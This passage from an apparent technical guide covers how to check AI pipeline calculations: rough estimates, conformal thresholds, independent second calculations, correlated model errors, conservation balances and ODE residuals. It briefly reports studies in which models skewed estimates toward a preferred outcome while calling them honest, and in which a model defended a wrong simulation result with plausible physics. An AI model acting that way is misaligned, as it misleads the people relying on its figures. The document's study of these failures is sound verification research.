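An estimator this good would rarely cause a false alarm at a threshold of 10. But five questions are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. The questions also come from a public collection, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

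Single answers were less dependable than the medians. Gemini's 30 estimates for the subway varied so much that at least one must have been more than 20 times too high. Their mean was five times too high, but their median was only 2.3 times too high. A verifier that uses a frontier model should therefore collect several estimates and take the median, which a few wild answers barely affect. This is consistent with the results for small models, because a median removes scatter but not an error that the answers share. The average of Claude's 30 subway answers was still 41% off, compared with 42% for a typical single answer.

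In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. They calculated the true values from survey data so that most would not already be in print. The median error was about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 37% to 71% for GPT-5.2, depending on how long it reasoned. Errors of that size are harmless when a check only flags answers that differ from the estimate by a factor of 10 or more, but a median doesn't measure how often a model misses badly.

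More reasoning did not consistently improve results across the models. The frontier models could also err in the same direction. On questions from an American health survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

It isn't clear that search improves estimates. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, access to web search increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the difference could be due to chance. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a different result on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. Models that could search news articles gave better ranges, and weaker models improved the most. The results may differ because news reports often contain figures close to the one a forecaster needs, while searches for an unpublished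 statistic mostly return figures for some other group.

For many practical questions, a few comparable cases may be as good as a model. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates of unpublished statistics with estimates from small random samples of the underlying data. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five data points, and combining a model's estimate with the data usually beat using the data alone. The study tested older models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, and newer ones may do better. Still, a builder who knows the heating bills of five similar pools already has a useful estimator.

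### Stated confidence intervals

Instead of choosing a threshold, a builder could ask the model for a 99% confidence range for the answer and raise an alarm whenever the assembled answer falls outside it. The false-alarm rate would be far higher than the expected 1%, because the ranges are too narrow.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested the ranges that language models give for their estimates, using FermiEval, a set of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Ranges that were supposed to contain the answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time on average. A verifier using them would flag about 35% of correct answers. Asking for more confidence barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, and 64% when it was asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest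 that a model's ranges reflect only some of the possibilities each time and leave out the tails. They tested only small, cheap or older models.

Larger models are overconfident too. Hobor and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. The best model in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 90% ranges that contained 79.1% of the outcomes. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. A fixed threshold around a model's single best estimate is therefore a better basis for an alarm than the range the model states.

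Conformal prediction, a statistical method for correcting such ranges, fixes most of this problem. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answers lay outside a model's ranges on questions with known answers, and widened its later ranges accordingly. The corrected 99% ranges contained the answer about 99% of the time. They also scored 54% better on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and misses. Hobor and colleagues used a similar method, after which most of their models' ranges contained the answer close to 95% of the time.

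The same idea can set the verifier's threshold without assuming a normal curve:

1. Collect n past questions of the kind the pipeline answers, with known correct answers.
2. Have the estimator answer each one, and record the size of its error in powers of ten.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the one at position (1 − f)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, where f is the false-alarm rate the builder will accept.

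With 99 past questions and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest error. A new correct answer has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, provided the new question is a typical member of the same group as the old ones. This condition matters because past questions from realFP, with gpt-oss-20b as the estimator, would give a threshold of more than a factor of 100 million, which is useless for a pipeline that calculates heating bills.

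### What the estimator should see

The estimator should work only from the question and its stated inputs, not the assembled answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites several experiments in which language models, like people, moved their estimates toward an arbitrary number they had seen. Suppose the answer gives a bill that is 24 times too small. If an otherwise correct estimate moved halfway toward that bill on a logarithmic scale, the two would differ by a factor of only 4.9, and a check with a threshold of 10 would miss the error.

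It is also better to hide the threshold, and what depends on it, from the model making the estimate. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates would send the donation to the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

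In one case, a good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and gradually lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly writing that the estimate was honest. A shift by a factor of 1.5 makes little difference to a check with a threshold of a factor of 10, unless the assembled answer is already close to the limit. A verifier can avoid the problem by getting the estimate first and then using a line of code to compare it with the answer.

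## Computing the answer again by a second route

A full second calculation can reveal that the pool's pipeline left out the boiler efficiency, because the omission changes the bill by 15% and two correct calculations from the same inputs should agree to within a percent or so. A rough estimate is too imprecise to reveal a difference that small. The second calculation takes more work than an estimate, and it helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

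### What makes a second calculation independent

Radiotherapy has long relied on second calculations. The treatment machine delivers radiation in monitor units, and a medical physicist calculates how many are needed to give the patient the prescribed dose. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2021) describes independent verification of this calculation as a mainstay of quality assurance. According to *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), an earlier AAPM report, TG-114, recommends a second calculation before every treatment, using an independent algorithm and independent data.

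A second calculation can expose a wrong formula if it uses a different algorithm, or a wrong input if it uses different data. If both calculations of the pool's bill use the ASHRAE formula or take the fuel price from the same outdated web page, they will share the resulting errors, and the two bills can match even though both are wrong.

In an AI pipeline, the two routes should also use different code and different models. A shared conversion routine could turn 680 Wh into 680 kWh in both calculations, and two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The second calculation also shouldn't have access to the first answer, for the same reason that a rough estimate shouldn't.

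Nusrat's own work shows that separately written calculations may not be independent. To test the code behind his benchmark, he had every solver written a second time without reference to the first version's solving code. An AI assistant wrote both versions from the same specification. They agreed almost perfectly on 60,000 cases, and the second version exposed five questions that allowed more than one defensible method. But when Nusrat later read the official report on radiation shielding, he found that a rule in the specification departed from it. Both versions had followed the wrong rule, so their agreement showed only that the code matched the specification.

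### How well language models check calculations

MedPhysBench tests whether language models can do such calculations and check other people's. Programs generate cases in radiotherapy, medical imaging, nuclear medicine and radiation shielding, and code that implements the official protocols computes the right answers. Ordinary code also grades the models, accepting calculations within 0.5% to 2% of the right answer. The benchmark has three kinds of task:

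- In a calculation, the model receives the inputs and works out the answer.
- In a worksheet check, it receives the inputs and a colleague's full working, and judges whether the working is correct.
- In a result check, it receives the inputs and only the colleague's final number.

Half of the colleagues' calculations are correct and half contain one planted error. In October 2026, Nusrat gave each of 12 models 600 calculations and 300 checks of each kind. The two most expensive models got half as many. The 12 models scored between 33.3% and 100% on the calculations.

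In both kinds of check, five models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with at most 4% false alarms: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A second calculation of this kind is cheap. The full run of GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.50, less than half a cent per item.

These detection rates partly reflect the size of the errors, since 85% of them changed the result by 5% or more. A rule that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range for that kind of case caught 37% of the errors, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The inputs were also always correct. If a colleague had copied the wrong field size, the model would have used the same wrong figure, so Nusrat doesn't consider either kind of check independent in the sense of TG-114. Medical physicists have not yet reviewed the questions and reference answers.

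### The second route's own mistakes

The other seven models were less dependable, especially when they saw only the result. For four of them, this significantly raised the false-alarm rate:

| Model | False alarms with the worksheet | False alarms with only the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.3% | 12.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.3% | 38.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 67.3% | 84.7% |

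The natural way to check a bare number is to calculate it again and compare. A model that does this will reject a correct number whenever its own calculation is wrong. Nusrat tested whether this explains the false alarms of the seven models, using the answers each had given when asked simply to calculate the same cases. He counted how often each model would have raised a false alarm if it had flagged every result that differed from its own answer. For five of the seven, this rate was within 2.7 percentage points of the model's actual false-alarm rate. A second calculation therefore raises false alarms about as often as it is wrong.

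The false alarm rate matters most when errors are rare. Nusrat estimated what would happen if 1% of the calculations reaching a check were wrong and the measured rates still held. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 98.7% of wrong results and flagged 10.7% of correct ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. This was the highest share among the seven models' result checks, and the lowest was 1%. Allowing for sampling error, no model's upper bound exceeded 14%.

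For the five strongest models, the estimated share of alarms that would be real ranged from 20% to 100%, but these estimates are imprecise. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At that rate, fewer than a third of its alarms would be real.

Acting on a false alarm can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the result checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b together raised 71 false alarms and proposed a wrong correction every time. A verifier should therefore never replace the first answer with the second just because they differ.

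Showing the working reduces false alarms for some models, but it can also make errors harder to catch. GPT-6 Luna caught 98.6% of the planted errors when shown only the result and 89.5% when shown the worksheet, excluding seven items whose error changed which quantity the colleague reported. With the worksheet, it missed 11 of the 44 errors in which the colleague had left out a factor. These errors are hard to see in a worksheet because every number follows correctly from the formula as written.

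### A targeted test of one missing correction

One planted error in the main test misled four of ten models, so Nusrat tested it separately. Dose falls with the square of the distance from the radiation source. In these cases, the hospital had calibrated its machine at a point slightly more than 100 cm from the source, while the treatment target was at exactly 100 cm. The dose at the target is therefore higher than the calibration suggests, and without a correction the patient receives 3.0% to 6.5% too much radiation.

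Nusrat gave six models the same 20 cases, each in five forms: a calculation, a correct worksheet, a faulty worksheet, a correct result and a wrong result. The counts below are out of 20.

| Model | Own calculations correct | Faulty worksheets caught | Wrong results caught | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
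| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. It then accepted every wrong result, because its own answer contained the same mistake, and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, so its alarms did more harm than good for this type of case. Sonnet 5.5 and the two other weaker models each accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 faulty worksheets.

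More surprisingly, Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results. It also flagged 6 correct results, and in 5 of those cases it proposed the value without the correction. Apparently it sometimes calculated less carefully when its task was to check, since the influence of the colleague's number would not explain why it flagged correct results.

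A builder can avoid this by giving the second model only the original question and comparing the answers in code. By Nusrat's counts, Claude Opus 5.5's own calculations would have exposed all 20 wrong results without a false alarm. GPT-6 Luna's would also have exposed all 20, with 3 false alarms instead of 7, because its three wrong answers contained other mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5's would still have exposed none. The test covers a single error, chosen because models had already missed it, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

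The comparison needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance will pass. Errors can also cancel, so two routes that reach the same final number may still differ in their steps. In the hardest calibration task, GPT-6 Luna gave 7 acceptable answers out of 20, and 4 of those contained two mistakes that offset each other.

### Programs that fail together

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same mistake as an imaginary colleague. Since the 1980s, software engineers have studied how often real, separately produced calculations share mistakes, because some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by different people, and compare their outputs. The usual argument for this technique, called N-version programming, depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently, so that two of them rarely fail on the same input.

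*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on a large scale. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

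Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The students came from two different universities, and in a preliminary analysis every common fault turned up at both. Knight and Leveson suspected that people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

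Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the technique may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common shared mistake again concerned geometry. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that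 passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Faulty programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they came from different agent systems, as happened in 87 of 158 such pairs. A majority vote of three programs still failed on fewer inputs than a single program, 131 on average compared with 387. This is partly because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so two good programs often outvoted a faulty one.

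### How often models give the same wrong answer

In other tests, different models have also tended to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) took pairs of models and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If each model had picked randomly among three wrong options, the two would have agreed a third of the time. Models agreed considerably more often than that, and two related versions of Meta's Llama chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so choosing two highly accurate models from rival companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

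*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, because the weaker models shared mistakes and outvoted it. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the majority was wrong, another model nearly always had the right answer.

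Different models can also make the same error consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and models from Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and each tended to repeat it when asked again. The evidence is weak because one comparison had only 12 shared wrong answers and the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

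*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of redundant programs. Twelve models, mostly small or older, solved 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Varying the prompt or the programming language helped much less than varying the model. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows, where a second program would be especially useful as a check.

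Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often two calculations will agree on a wrong number. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, but a calculation can go wrong in many ways, and two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same number. If two calculations do agree on a wrong number, their errors probably have a common cause.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose that two routes are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and that they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. A verifier flags a question when the two answers differ. The table shows how the verifier's performance depends on how many of the first route's errors the second one repeats.

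| First route's errors that the second repeats | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 (independent) | 90% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| 30 of 100 | 70% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 90 of 100 | 10% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

In the third row, for example, both routes are wrong on 50 questions, each is wrong alone on another 50, and both are right on the remaining 850. They agree on 900 answers, of which 50, or 5.6%, are wrong. With only one route, 10% of the answers would be wrong. Accepting only the answers on which both routes agree cuts the error rate by almost nine tenths if errors are independent, but by less than a tenth in the last row.

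The false-alarm rate falls as the two routes become more alike. A builder who sees few disagreements may conclude that the pipeline is accurate when the second route is only repeating the pipeline's errors. The builder can check for this by planting errors, or using questions with known answers, and counting how many errors the second route repeats.

Nusrat's data allow such a count for models that answered the same calculations twice. GPT-6 Luna gave 39 wrong answers in its first run and repeated 12 of them, within the tolerance, in its second. Comparing the two runs would have caught the other 27 (69%) but also flagged 25 of 561 correct answers (4.5%). For gpt-oss-120b, the second run repeated only 7 of 86 errors. Running the same model again can thus catch many of its errors.

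But an average over many questions can hide a kind of error that a model repeats almost every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the distance correction in 19 of the 20 relevant calculations in the main test. When Nusrat asked for more reasoning, it still left it out in 14 of 20. The last row of the table applies to this error, and rerunning the same model would be almost useless as a check.

### The pool by a second route

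Published figures on energy use give a second way to estimate the pool's bill. In one study, 41 Norwegian indoor pools used an average of about 4,000 kWh a year per square metre of water surface. Other estimates range from 2,800 kWh for a Finnish facility to an average of 5,200 kWh for continental and northern Europe. At 4,000 kWh per square metre, a 312.5 m² pool uses 1.25 million kWh a year, which costs 125,000 euros at 10 cents per kWh.

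The second route doesn't use the evaporation formula, the heat per kilogram, the hours in a year or the boiler efficiency. It shares only the pool's area and the energy price with the first route, so comparing the two answers wouldn't reveal an error in either of those inputs.

However, the published figures cover the whole building, including lighting, ventilation and showers, rather than evaporation alone. Even a pool's own energy use includes more than evaporation. ENERGY STAR (2023), the energy-efficiency programme, also counts heat lost to the surrounding air and ground, as well as electricity for the pump. The evaporation bill should therefore be well below 125,000 euros, and the correct bill of 43,800 euros is about a third of that amount.

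| Pipeline's answer | Implied energy per m² a year | Compared with 4,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bill | 1,402 kWh | 35% |
| Unit slip | 1.4 million kWh | 350 times as much |
| Days used for hours | 58 kWh | 1.5% |
| Boiler efficiency left out | 1,191 kWh | 30% |
| Vapour pressure of the room air not subtracted | About 3,650 kWh | 91% |

Comparing the answer with the published figure clearly reveals the unit slip. It also reveals the use of days for hours, because evaporation can hardly account for only 1.5% of the energy that an indoor pool uses. The comparison does not catch the missing boiler efficiency, since real figures for pools vary by far more than 15%.

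A verifier that treats 4,000 kWh as an estimate of the evaporation loss would find that the wrong answer caused by the vapour-pressure error fits much better than the correct one. To catch the error, the builder needs to know what share of the building's energy goes into evaporation. If measurements at similar pools showed that share to be a third, the published range would imply an evaporation loss of 930 to 1,730 kWh per square metre, and the wrong answer would be more than twice the upper limit. The share must come from outside the pipeline, because a builder who chose it after seeing the answer could make almost any answer fit.

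A second model that works out the bill from the original question could catch all four errors, including the missing boiler efficiency, because the comparison can use a tolerance of about 1%. But it would miss any error that it also made. It is especially likely to repeat the boiler efficiency error, because the calculation looks complete without the efficiency and still gives a believable bill.

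## Conservation laws and balances

When a pipeline calculates the fuel needed to keep a pool warm but leaves out the boiler's efficiency, an energy balance can expose the omission even if a second calculation would repeat it. Energy is conserved, so the energy in the fuel times the boiler's efficiency must equal the heat the pool loses. If the pipeline's figures don't satisfy this equation, at least one of them is wrong.

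The same reasoning works for anything that one can count across a fixed boundary. Over any period,

amount in − amount out + amount produced − increase in the amount stored = 0.

The third term, which accounts for production and consumption, is zero for energy, but a methane balance needs it because chemical reactions can produce or use up methane. The verifier puts the pipeline's figures into the left-hand side, and the result is the residual.

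### Setting the tolerance

Even a correct answer usually leaves a small residual because of rounding. Suppose the pool's pipeline reports a heat loss of 372,000 kWh and fuel of 438,000 kWh, both to the nearest 1,000. The residual is

438,000 × 0.85 − 372,000 = 300 kWh.

Rounding can put each figure off by up to 500 kWh, so the tolerance for the residual is 0.85 × 500 + 500 = 925 kWh, or 0.25% of the heat. If the pipeline omits the 85% efficiency, it reports 372,000 kWh for both figures, and the residual is −55,800 kWh, about 60 times the tolerance.

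The verifier should take the 0.85 from the question, not from the pipeline, since the faulty figures balance at an efficiency of 1.

A balance that omits a term will reject correct answers. Suppose the pool holds 500 m³ of water and the fuel figure includes warming it from 10 to 28°C at the start of the year. This warming takes about 10,500 kWh, more than ten times the tolerance, so the balance has to count it as stored heat.

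The tolerance grows with the number of rounded figures. If a sum has n figures, each rounded to the nearest r, the total can be off by nr/2 at worst, but its typical error is only r√(n/12). For 20 accounts rounded to the nearest 1,000 euros, the worst error is 10,000 euros and the typical error is about 1,300. If the tolerance is set to the worst case, rounding alone can't cause a false alarm. A tighter tolerance catches more errors but also raises some false alarms.

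Simulations often have numerical errors larger than rounding error because they replace continuous change with small steps. *AutoMOOSE* (2026), an AI agent that simulates materials, rejects a run if a quantity that should stay constant drifts by more than one part in 100,000. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) uses a looser rule for AI-written programs that model power grids. Generation must match consumption plus losses to within 0.5 MW or 0.5% of consumption, whichever is larger. The fixed limit applies to grids that consume less than 100 MW, where a percentage alone could be too strict.

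A builder who isn't sure whether a residual comes from numerical error can rerun the simulation with smaller steps. Numerical error shrinks with the step size, while a residual caused by a missing term remains.

### Errors that leave the balance intact

The unit slip passes the pool's energy balance. It raises the heat loss to 372.3 million kWh and the fuel to 438 million kWh, so both sides are 1,000 times too large and the residual is still zero. The balance would detect the slip only if it affected just one side. Using days for hours and the vapour-pressure error also change both sides by the same factor, so the balance does not detect them either.

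*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports the same limitation in factory simulations built by AI agents. Eight checks on the simulated factory's behaviour flagged 16 of 30 models with silent errors and 21 of 207 valid ones. None of the checks detected a wrong time unit, because models with that error were internally consistent and only a comparison with the specification could reveal it. Most of the false alarms came from Little's law, a balance for queues in which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. The law holds over long periods, but the test runs were short and one factory started with a large queue. One model with a wrong time unit also failed this check, but for the same reason as the valid models.

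A balance can also close almost perfectly on a badly wrong answer. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher new to the field who used AI assistants to simulate graphene growing on copper in a reactor. The mass balance did expose one mistake, when a version of the program combined densities from the centres of its grid cells with flows at the edges. This caused an error of 4.4%, far outside the limits of 0.3% to 1% set in advance.

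In a later version, Claude Opus 4.6 had inverted the gas density formula, and graphene covered the copper about 200 times too fast. The mass balance still closed to nearly machine precision, because it only checks that the carbon leaving the gas reaches the surface and doesn't constrain how fast. When asked about the speed, the model defended the result three times with plausible physics, and the researchers found the faults only by going through the program by hand.

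### Six models solving differential equations

Timing errors matter most when the answer is a trajectory, meaning a list of states at successive times, such as a satellite's positions and velocities. A correct trajectory satisfies a differential equation that gives the rate of change at each moment from the current state.

In *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, Rushdi (2026) had six frontier models produce solution trajectories for ordinary differential equations (ODEs) and tested two signals that a verifier can calculate without knowing the correct trajectory. The conservation residual, R, measures how much a quantity that should stay constant, such as energy, drifts along the trajectory. Step consistency, S, measures whether the trajectory obeys the equation from one step to the next.

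The models failed in three ways:

- In catastrophic divergence, the trajectory goes far off course. R catches this.
- In trivial-invariant collapse, the trajectory satisfies the conservation law in an empty way, for example by standing still.
- In phase drift, the trajectory has the right shape but the wrong timing.

S is meant to catch the second and third kinds of failure, which R can miss. For each model, Rushdi ranked the trajectories by S and by true error. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.77 and 0.99. It stayed between 0.81 and 0.90 when Rushdi left out one task at a time.

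These correlations make S a good way to choose the best of several trajectories from one model, which is useful because some of the models gave answers to identical prompts with errors that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. But a rank correlation doesn't give the value of S above which an answer is unacceptable, so a builder has to set that threshold from trajectories with known errors, separately for each model if necessary.

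Rushdi also told the models to preserve the conserved quantity, and some then produced trajectories that preserved it but were still wrong. A small R is therefore weaker evidence of correctness if the prompt asks for it, much as a balanced ledger is weaker evidence if an agent has forced it to balance. Models may also conserve a quantity without being told to. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) gave language models an unexplained series of numbers describing how heat spreads, and the models' continuations roughly conserved the total heat.

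### R and S on an oscillator

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how R and S differ. In suitable units its position x obeys x'' = −x, meaning that its acceleration is always equal and opposite to its position. If v is the velocity, then x' = v and v' = −x, and the energy (x² + v²)/2 never changes. Released from x = 1 at rest, the weight follows

x = cos t, v = −sin t.

On a chart of v against x, this is a circle of radius 1. Suppose a pipeline returns x = cos(1.05t), v = −sin(1.05t). The energy is exactly 1/2 at all times, so R is zero, but this path goes around the circle 5% too fast. At t = 30 it has turned through 31.5 radians instead of 30, which puts it almost a quarter of a cycle ahead. The weight is then at x = 0.996, when the correct position is 0.154. A path that stays at x = 1 and v = 0 also has a constant energy of 1/2.

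To calculate S, the verifier takes each state in the list, works out where the equation would take it by the next listed time, and compares that with the next listed state. For the oscillator, a step of length h leads exactly to

x cos h + v sin h, v cos h − x sin h.

One convenient version of S is the gap between this state and the listed one, divided by the distance the state should have moved. With steps of 0.1, the correct state moves 0.100 along the chart. The fast path misses the correct state by 0.005, so S is 5%. The frozen path misses it by the full 0.100, so S is 100%.

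| Path | Energy at t = 30 | S | Distance from the correct state at t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Unchanged | 0% | 0 |
| 5% too fast | Unchanged | 5% | 1.36 |
| Frozen at the start | Unchanged | 100% | 1.30 |
| Euler's method, steps of 0.1 | 20 times too large | 5% | 3.5 |

The last row shows divergence. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, assumes that x and v keep changing at their current rates throughout each step. On this equation it adds 1% to the energy at every step, which is clearly visible in R.

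S needs a tolerance too. With time steps of 0.1, rounding x and v to three decimals can produce an S of up to 1.4%, which is still well below the fast path's 5%. Rounding to two decimals can produce 14%, which would hide the 5%. Comparing states a full unit of time apart fixes this, because S for the fast path is still about 5%, while rounding to two decimals accounts for at most 1.5%.

The verifier's own calculation must also be accurate. If the verifier advanced each state by a single Euler step, it would compute an S of 5% for the correct path and 7% for the fast one. It would find nothing wrong with the path in the last row, because the same calculation produced that path.

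### How much a small residual proves

S measures local errors, which can add up. The fast path gains 0.05 radians per unit of time, or 1.5 radians by t = 30. To keep the phase within 0.1 radians until then, S would have to stay below about 0.3%. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for this oscillator. At time t, a path that runs at λ times the right speed is 2|sin((λ − 1)t/2)| away from the correct state. If the path runs 5% too fast, the distance first reaches its maximum of 2 at about t = 63, when the path and the correct state are on opposite sides of the circle.

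Local errors don't always build up like this. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, notes that most small disturbances of this oscillator have a small effect, but the effect of a disturbance in time with the oscillation keeps growing.

Chaotic systems are worse, because any small disturbance grows exponentially at first. Corless solved the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic example with three variables, with the solver's error tolerance set to 10⁻⁸ and then 10⁻⁹. At t = 50 the two solutions shared no correct digits, yet both nearly satisfied the equations, with residuals of at most 0.00016 and 0.00002. A small S therefore doesn't show that a long-range chaotic forecast is accurate. It can still support statistics such as how often the system visits a given region, which are far less sensitive to disturbances. A solver's tolerance setting is also a poor threshold for S,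 since the largest residual in the first run was over 10,000 times the tolerance.

Some pipelines report states too far apart to calculate S. Such pipelines can still be checked with a budget, which compares the change in a quantity with the flows that should have caused it. Lassen and colleagues prove that budgets are weaker than testing the equation itself at every moment, but stricter than conservation checks if the budgets include a quantity that changes. Over the first unit of time, the fast path moves the weight by −0.502, but its reported velocities add up to a movement of only −0.479. The budget for position catches this error, which the energy check misses. However, budgets miss errors that cancel within the period. For example, the pool's annual energy balance would close even if the pipeline overstated January's fuel and understated July's by the same amount.

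The verifier's choice of conserved quantity also matters. Total mass is a simple sum over the state, and Flouris (2026), in *Structure-preserving fidelity diagnostics for partial differential equations*, shows that the common Runge–Kutta time-stepping methods conserve such sums exactly, however large the steps. A mass balance can still reveal that a program is losing mass, but not whether its steps are small enough. Energy depends on squares of the state values and usually drifts, so an energy balance can help detect steps that are too large.

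For each of five physical systems, Flouris trained simple models on data from several imperfect solvers. He scored each model by its largest violation of a known conservation law, symmetry or similar property, relative to the size of the terms involved. On four systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.94 with the true error. On the fifth, a two-dimensional fluid flow, the correlation was −0.62, and the model that best satisfied the conservation laws was third best of four at predicting the flow. Rushdi's high correlations for S may therefore not hold for conservation checks, or for every kind of equation.

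### Bookkeeping as a conservation law

Double-entry bookkeeping applies the same principle to money. Every transaction goes into at least two accounts, with equal totals on the debit and credit sides. If the pool buys fuel for 43,800 euros, the bookkeeper debits the fuel account and credits cash with that amount. Total debits minus total credits must then be zero, and the balance sheet must satisfy

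assets − liabilities − equity = 0.

When amounts are exact, the tolerance can be a single cent. But the books still balance if the bookkeeper forgets a fuel purchase, swaps two digits and enters 48,300 euros on both sides, or charges the fuel to repairs. Catching these errors takes a figure from outside the ledger. The bank statement would show the first two because the cash wouldn't match, but it wouldn't show the wrong account.

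A more demanding balance links the individual transactions to the final statement. For each account, the opening balance plus the period's entries must equal the closing balance. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used this relation to find where language models make accounting errors. They generated 710 cases from human-written accounting rules and business scenarios. In each, a model received the opening balances and documents such as invoices and bank statements, and had to write the journal entries and the final balance sheet. In 230 cases the documents contradicted each other, and the model was supposed to report the contradiction instead.

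For the other 480 cases, the researchers scored to the cent both the balance sheet that the model reported and the one that an ordinary bookkeeping program produced from the model's entries.

| Model | Reported sheet correct | Replayed sheet correct | Gap in percentage points | Entries written, relative to the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
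| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
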